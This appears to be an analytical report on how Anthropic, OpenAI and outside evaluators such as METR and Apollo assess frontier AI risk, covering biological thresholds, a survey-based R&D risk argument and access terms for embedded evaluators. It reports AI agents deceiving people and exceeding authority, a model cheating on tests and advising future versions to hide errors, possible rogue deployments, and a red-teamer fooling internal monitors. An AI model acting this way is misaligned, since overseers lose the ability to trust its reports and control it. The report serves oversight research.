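Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team used the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if the two groups were equally good, at least two non-specialist teams would still beat all the specialists 20% of the time. The figure of 72.5 days is an estimate and did not come from a comparison.

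In the chemical tests, however, the model had difficulty proposing anything beyond the published literature without special prompting. It made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. Anthropic concluded that the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But it concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, and that it might already be able to replace experts in a few areas. Anthropic said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

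These conclusions are consistent, because a model can help experts without being able to replace them. However, Anthropic added replacement to the CB-2 threshold only on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card. It said the revision was meant to better track the threat that concerned it. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, a model had previously reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the old definition of the capability.

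The revision made the threshold easier to reach in one respect. The old version applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one also covers weapons with comparable consequences. Mythos 5 might therefore have fallen short of the old threshold too, for a different reason. Still, a developer that changes a threshold shortly before applying it should report the result under both versions, so that readers can tell whether the change affected the outcome.

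Another company's wording might also have produced a different answer. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes models that can "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to this, though how close depends on whether "enable" means making something possible or only making it more likely. Under OpenAI's text, a model that reached the threshold would have to stay in its current state until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Similar evidence can therefore have very different consequences under the two frameworks.

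Critics also object to the kind of evidence the decision relied on. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that the difficulty of measuring such capabilities creates a bias towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The bias arises if a developer needs positive proof before it declares a threshold crossed, because the trials that could provide that proof are slow and small. In September, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of had first appeared in May.

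The finding had a smaller practical effect than the label suggests. Anthropic gave Fable 5, the version for general use, new classifiers that block requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older model. It planned to give only vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. Its policy calls for broadly similar protections for a model that has reached CB-2.

The remaining risk comes mainly from states. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it, and states are among the actors best able to use the model's help. Anthropic did not believe that states were prioritising such attempts, and it rated the overall risk as low, but higher than for any previous model. That rating therefore depends on a judgement about the intentions of foreign governments.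 Biological tests can't check that judgement, and intelligence agencies are better placed to make it than an AI company.

### When to reassess after release

A risk assessment can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Suppose the developer in the numerical example released its model after lowering its probability estimate to 3.4%. Six months later, researchers discover a better prompting method, which shows that the original test missed 60% of dangerous models rather than 30%. The developer should raise its estimate to 6.6% and then repeat the test with the new method. UK AISI's finding that larger token budgets substantially raise cyber scores is a reason to reassess every earlier rule-out that relied on small budgets.

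New tools can change what a model can do. A model that can only write text may become much more dangerous with access to a network scanner or automated laboratory equipment. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if changes, such as major new features or letting customers train the model further, mean the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The company also commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

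Incidents can show that assessors looked for the danger in the wrong place. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards it used for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. But the agents had been running in an internal test. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing with tools, a weakness that better evidence about the released product would not have revealed.

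Anthropic reassesses risk mainly through regularly scheduled risk reports. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Neither rule clearly covers a released model that turns out to be more capable than the company had thought, so a finding of that kind could go unreported for up to six months, until the next risk report.

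The EU Code ties updates more closely to the original argument. Developers have to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, new tools or new evidence about the tests, has materially undermined their justification for accepting its risks. They are also expected to describe in advance the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the invented model that broke into neglected company networks, these could include breaking into a network with active defenders, or a police report that a gang had used the model to extort a firm.

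## A developer's risk judgement under outside review

A developer that writes out its reasons for accepting a risk gives outsiders a chance to check them. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and one case is public in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR spent about two months assessing this argument. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

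### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic was worried about AI models doing most of the research in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. One country might then gain a lasting lead over all others, or models with dangerous goals might turn new technology against people. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how likely this was, but their best guess was that no other AI threat was more likely to transform the world. They still rated the current risk as very low. Their argument, parts of which they left implicit, has five premises:

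1. A catastrophe of this kind becomes plausible once models can automate nearly everything people do to advance R&D in an important field.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for the other fields.
3. A model that could fully automate AI research could also replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace such a researcher, even after three months of improvements to the software around it.
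5. Anthropic's other models are less capable than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic considered the model's limits a sufficient reason to call the risk low, so its argument does not rely on safeguards. If the fourth premise is false, the argument contains no other reason to think the risk is low.

By February, most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support that premise. Opus 4.6 reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of machine-learning problems. On a second set, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. But the model solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average, and Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that AI progress had not sped up much over the past year.

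Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and a better harness. According to the risk report, none of them thought so. They mentioned that the model could not manage a vaguely defined task for a week on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

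### What the survey could show

Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and Anthropic contacted them again. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, and counted the reply as a "no". METR thought it would have been more accurate to report that 15 people chose "unlikely" after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

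Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could correct only answers that overstated the risk. It was reasonable to check whether they had misunderstood the question, but if any of the other 11 had misunderstood it and given too low a probability, nobody would have found out. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of these exchanges.

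METR was more concerned about the answer options, because the lowest one, "unlikely", covered every probability from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague, they would all have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the result in the same words. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

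The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher tier in the company's system of safety levels. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all of them had chosen "unlikely", up to about 21% of technical staff could have disagreed, by the exact 95% interval also used for a model that fails all its attempts. Surveying 160 people would have narrowed that range but still wouldn't have distinguished a 40% chance from a 1% chance.

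Even with better wording and more respondents, the survey would depend on people accurately judging AI's effect on their own work. METR's experience running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity made it sceptical that people can do this. It especially doubted that they could predict the best possible performance of a model they had hardly used. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the experience its employees drew on was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

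### Two gaps in the reasoning

Even a perfect survey would have supported only the fourth premise. METR also questioned the first two.

METR thought the second premise, that AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, was likely true, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for it. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, or run trials to see where models help researchers most. METR did not investigate the premise in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A biologist might know of a branch of weapons research in which a model could do most of the work long before it could replace an AI researcher.

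The first premise concerns full automation, but models could also greatly speed up research without it. In METR's example, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still decide what to study. If deciding what to study takes 10% of a project's time and models reduce the other 90% to almost nothing, research becomes about ten times as fast, provided nothing else holds it up. If people's share is 25%, research is still about four times as fast. Scarce computing power could reduce these gains considerably. Anthropic's argument did not consider cases where partial automation greatly speeds up research.

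This omission is surprising because Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt stricter protections when models can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 met neither condition, but its analysis mainly addressed full automation. In the survey, a typical respondent thought the model could not replace a junior researcher, yet the median respondent estimated that it had raised their own productivity by 100%. Such estimates may be badly wrong, and doubling one person's output doesn't double the progress of a whole company, but they are still a reason to look at acceleration more closely.

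### How METR graded the argument

METR assesses each major claim in a risk report on three criteria:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, or leaves ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence.
- **Agreement with the claim:** whether METR believes that evidence from the report or from other sources strongly supports the claim.

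Anthropic could fix the miscount of the person who never directly answered by rewriting a sentence, since this was a problem with the information. The "under 50%" option was a problem with rigour that rewriting couldn't fix, because the 16 answers didn't show what probabilities people had in mind.

METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. These were METR's grades for the main claims in the updated version of its review:

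| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate R&D in key fields and is not very close to doing so | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | significant issues | not applicable | uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
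| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | sufficient | not applicable | agree |

METR agreed with Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion, but was uncertain whether the conclusion followed from the starting point. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence. METR had tested Opus 4.6 on its usual software tasks and on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The public had also been using the model for months, with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence useful but not sufficient.

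METR found no critical issues, but this could easily make the argument look stronger than it is. The grades measure how much a flaw affects the conclusion, and METR already had other reasons to accept the conclusion. Without those reasons, it would probably have requested much more information and classified some issues as critical if the answers had not reassured it. The same survey flaw can therefore be graded "significant" for a model that has been in use for months and "critical" for a new one.

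### Anthropic's corrections

METR (2026) published two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one accounts for two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered the key question and that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. Leaving out "modest" had made the result sound stronger, because a model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might do so after major ones.

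METR removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated review because of these expected changes. Four significant issues remained: the answer options, the doubts about employees' self-assessment, the missing argument for using AI research as an indicator, and the neglect of partial automation. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of its evidence more accurate but would not add evidence. METR recommended that readers use the original review.

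### When a model has no public record

A reviewer who assesses a model before release can't rely on evidence from months of public use. If METR had seen only the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. An outside expert with the same report just before launch would therefore have had good reason to reject the "very low" rating, even though the rating was probably correct.

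A lack of reports after months of public use is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if people would be likely to notice and report it. Suppose a reviewer initially believes there is a 10% chance that a model can automate an important field of research. If it could, there would be an 80% chance of credible reports within three months. If none appear, the probability that the model has the capability falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. But companies might keep such a success secret. If that reduced the chance of credible reports to 40%, the probability would fall only to about 6%. Before release, this evidence isn't available, so the probability stays at 10%.

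A sensitive enough test could make up for this, but Anthropic's best tests had mostly stopped being informative. An outside evaluator's tests can fail too, as METR's did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Waiting for public use also has a drawback for this threat, because Anthropic's staff use its models before customers do. A model that could greatly accelerate AI research might begin doing so inside the company months before release. METR recommended that Anthropic track measures that could give earlier warning, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on inputs to AI research. For risks from misaligned models, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as much more promising than assessing a single model at release. METR had just completed a first assessment of this kind, covering the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta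 and OpenAI. Regular reviews would let outsiders build a record of how models behave inside companies, which could partly replace the missing record of public use.

### What other reviews could judge

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and the unredacted report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also interviewed key employees. METR could therefore judge whether the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version mattered to the argument, and it found the redactions reasonable. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had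 improved its report in the meantime.

For Opus 4, METR considered the evidence in the report strong enough to support the conclusion that the risk was low. The model often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, so it was much easier to argue that it was too weak to be dangerous. METR could not establish whether the model had harmful inclinations that it never wrote down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR pointed out that pursuing a bad goal might require only simple reasoning.

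In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. It could not determine from Anthropic's evidence how much else had gone undetected. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

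The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio conducted a pilot review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk. In this kind of review, as MCNAIR describes it, outside reviewers receive all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement and get answers to follow-up questions. They can check whether the data support the conclusion, but unless they also test the model themselves, they can't tell whether better prompts or a longer experiment would have revealed more. SecureBio's reviews are narrow, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic had also consulted SecureBio about which biological and chemical threats to prioritise. This probably helped SecureBio understand the threat models, but may have made them harder for it to question.

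The February risk report shows why such a review requires biologists. In one trial it cites, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio of about 2.5 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protections. But the 63% score had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 even if the 25% was exact. A statistician can see from this that the trial does not settle whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic also reported that every participant's plan contained critical failures, and it takes a biologist to judge whether those failures would stop a real attacker. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6.

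### Later reviews and the question of acceleration

METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed greatly in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, assuming its evidence was accurate, but could not check that evidence independently.

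Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research, though Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that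 most influenced METR's view of the risk.

Anthropic had estimated in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The two estimates may be compatible, because if progress had doubled and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress between 1.5 and 2 times as fast. The investigation thus found substantial acceleration while people were still doing part of the research. METR had said in May that Anthropic's argument left out this possibility.

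## Access and independence for outside evaluators

Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data for its November 2026 review than for its October one, so METR could check more of Anthropic's reasoning. Outside evaluators can find out more with this kind of access, and other people can trust the findings more if the evaluators are independent of the developer. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a programme for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. The two programmes differ in what evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

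### What each level of access can answer

There are roughly six levels of access, and each helps with different questions about risk:

| Access to | Questions it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| the public model | What can an ordinary customer do with the model? | whether the model is unable to do something or merely refuses |
| the model without safeguards | What could someone do who got round the safeguards? | whether the safeguards work |
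| raw visible reasoning | Did the model recognise the test, cheat or hold back? | whether training taught the model not to write such things down |
| internal test results and transcripts | How does the model behave inside the company, and did the developer report its tests fairly? | anything in records the developer did not hand over |
| training records | Did training reward cheating or penalise suspicious reasoning? | how staff interpreted the records and what they decided |
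| staff | What do the records leave out, and are the developer's statements accurate? | anything staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

Evaluators can test a public model without the developer's help, but they seldom do so with the leading American models. Of the 15 model evaluations listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

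For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, the raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version without safeguards. An evaluator needs the final model to check the safeguards, and UK AISI could not properly test the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them and had confirmed the fix through its own red-teaming (organised attempts to break the safeguards). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

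Training records matter most when a finished model might hide something. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing the finished model, which might have learned not to write down suspicious thoughts.

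Training can also bring out behaviour that never appears in a short test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review, and that person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

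A single interview is unlikely to reveal a problem that few employees know about. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 researchers know about a problem. If an evaluator interviews one researcher chosen at random, there is a 10% chance that the researcher knows about it. The chance of reaching at least one who knows rises to about 41% with five interviews and 89% with 20. These figures assume that everyone answers honestly and that the evaluator selects the interviewees at random. If the company selects them, it could offer only researchers who don't know about the problem, which would reduce the chance to zero even if nobody lies.

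### The four parts of independence

A developer may pay outside evaluators, select them, set the question they study, and decide whether they can publish. Evaluators can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

METR is not paid for its evaluations, but a developer could prevent the next one by withholding model access and computing credits. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a commercial business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It has a more conventional conflict of interest, because it could lose later contracts if it writes a critical report.

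Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports. The Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence that this access puts pressure on evaluators, even without threats from the developer. METR and Redwood Research edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. The two organisations stood by their findings and said that, apart from these redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

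What outside evaluators test can matter as much as who they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about safety or provide additional evidence for them. Evaluators who check only a developer's claims may find that every claim is true and still miss a danger that the claims don't cover.

A developer's control over what an evaluator publishes can range from a veto over the whole text to the removal of a few confidential details. In 2025, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. They informally understood that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information rather than approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June 2026 were stricter because its communications and legal team had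 to approve METR's post.

METR and Redwood also accepted limits on their access in a pilot at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* states that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

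A redaction is less damaging if a trusted outsider has seen what is missing. METR judged Anthropic's redactions in 2025 by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computing power Anthropic had effectively used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details secret, but persuaded the company to describe publicly what kind of information it had shared. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

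### One assessment across four developers

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, tested how much outsiders could learn with unusually broad access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how they themselves used these models. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement.

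METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

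METR judged the agents' abilities by combining six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with the companies' information about internal use. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

To assess the agents' motives, METR drew on public incidents, incidents companies had reported to it privately, and information about how the companies trained their models. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

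Whether an attempt would succeed depended largely on monitoring. METR thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning would likely work, because information about their internal design indicated that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning.

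METR says this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The limit still relies partly on the companies' own statements, for example that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's corrected answer in 2025 shows that a company can make such a statement in good faith and still be wrong. The evidence about monitoring was also uneven, because METR tested OpenAI's system from the inside only after publishing the report.

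### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators embedded in AI companies be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, though Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

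On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | information for a narrowly defined investigation | only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | more information | without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
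| Third | similar to an employee's | similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

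Anthropic cannot veto what METR writes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a clear improvement on the informal understanding of 2025, which would have given METR little protection if Anthropic had disliked its conclusions.

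SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, though Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Anthropic defends its right to approve new evaluators' reports as a temporary measure while the evaluators learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. But readers know least about an evaluator during its first review, and they can't tell whether a favourable report reflects the evidence or the approval process.

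CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, whereas UA.News lists them among the things Anthropic can remove from publications. The difference matters for architecture. If METR can study the architecture but not publish it, METR can still check and report whether a new model could reason at length without writing its reasoning down. If METR can't see the architecture, it has to rely on Anthropic's word for a fact that was crucial to the Frontier Risk Report.

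Even when evaluators have seen everything they need, the facts that decide their conclusions may be confidential, as some were in METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR has the right to dispute redactions, so it can warn readers that something important is missing. But a government that had to act on the report would still need to see the confidential evidence or trust METR's summary.

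### OpenAI's first phase

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for three of them, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also covers the fourth, Transluce:

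| Assessor | Task | Access or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
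| Transluce | look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. Within the selected training run, it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The agreement on its second task, the test of monitoring, was still preliminary when OpenAI made the announcement.

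Goodfire is less clearly an outside check. Mowshowitz compares its task to contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a team that mainly helps OpenAI fix its models has a different job from one that tells the public whether those models are safe.

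Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence includes code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also query versions of a model that OpenAI saved during training, which may show when a behaviour first appeared.

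OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or OpenAI's intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information supports Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

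Apollo can publish information from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that monitoring of an internal model was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report the failure if it found one. If it found no usable records and OpenAI declined to attest to the fact, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

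The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do a lot of damage. But it gives OpenAI influence over the information that is hardest to find elsewhere. It may also expose the source. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that the monitoring was off, OpenAI learns that somebody mentioned it, and if only a few approved employees knew, OpenAI may easily guess who it was.

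Critics argue that this falls well short of what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot is worthwhile and the assessors credible, but agrees that it does not fulfil the pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and did not mention Altman's promise.

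OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors get deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

Ahmad's point is strongest for narrow questions. To find out whether one training run rewarded deception, METR would learn far more from the run's transcripts than from office messages. But staff conversations are often where an outsider would first hear about a problem nobody had thought to include in the agreement. "Employee-like" doesn't accurately describe Apollo's access, because an employee who couldn't use Slack or speak freely to most colleagues would struggle to do the job.

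Anthropic's programme is less open than OpenAI's in one respect. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for its whole report, while OpenAI says its assessors can publish once it has redacted confidential information.

### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may be a minor inconvenience for someone who wants to explain a technical detail, but for someone who believes management is hiding a problem, it removes the main reason to approach an outsider.

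Developers have some reason to be cautious. They fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, especially if the same people work for several companies. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. The companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observation would make confidential conversations harder, and the bar could make it difficult for one team to compare developers, which was one of the main strengths of the Frontier Risk Report.

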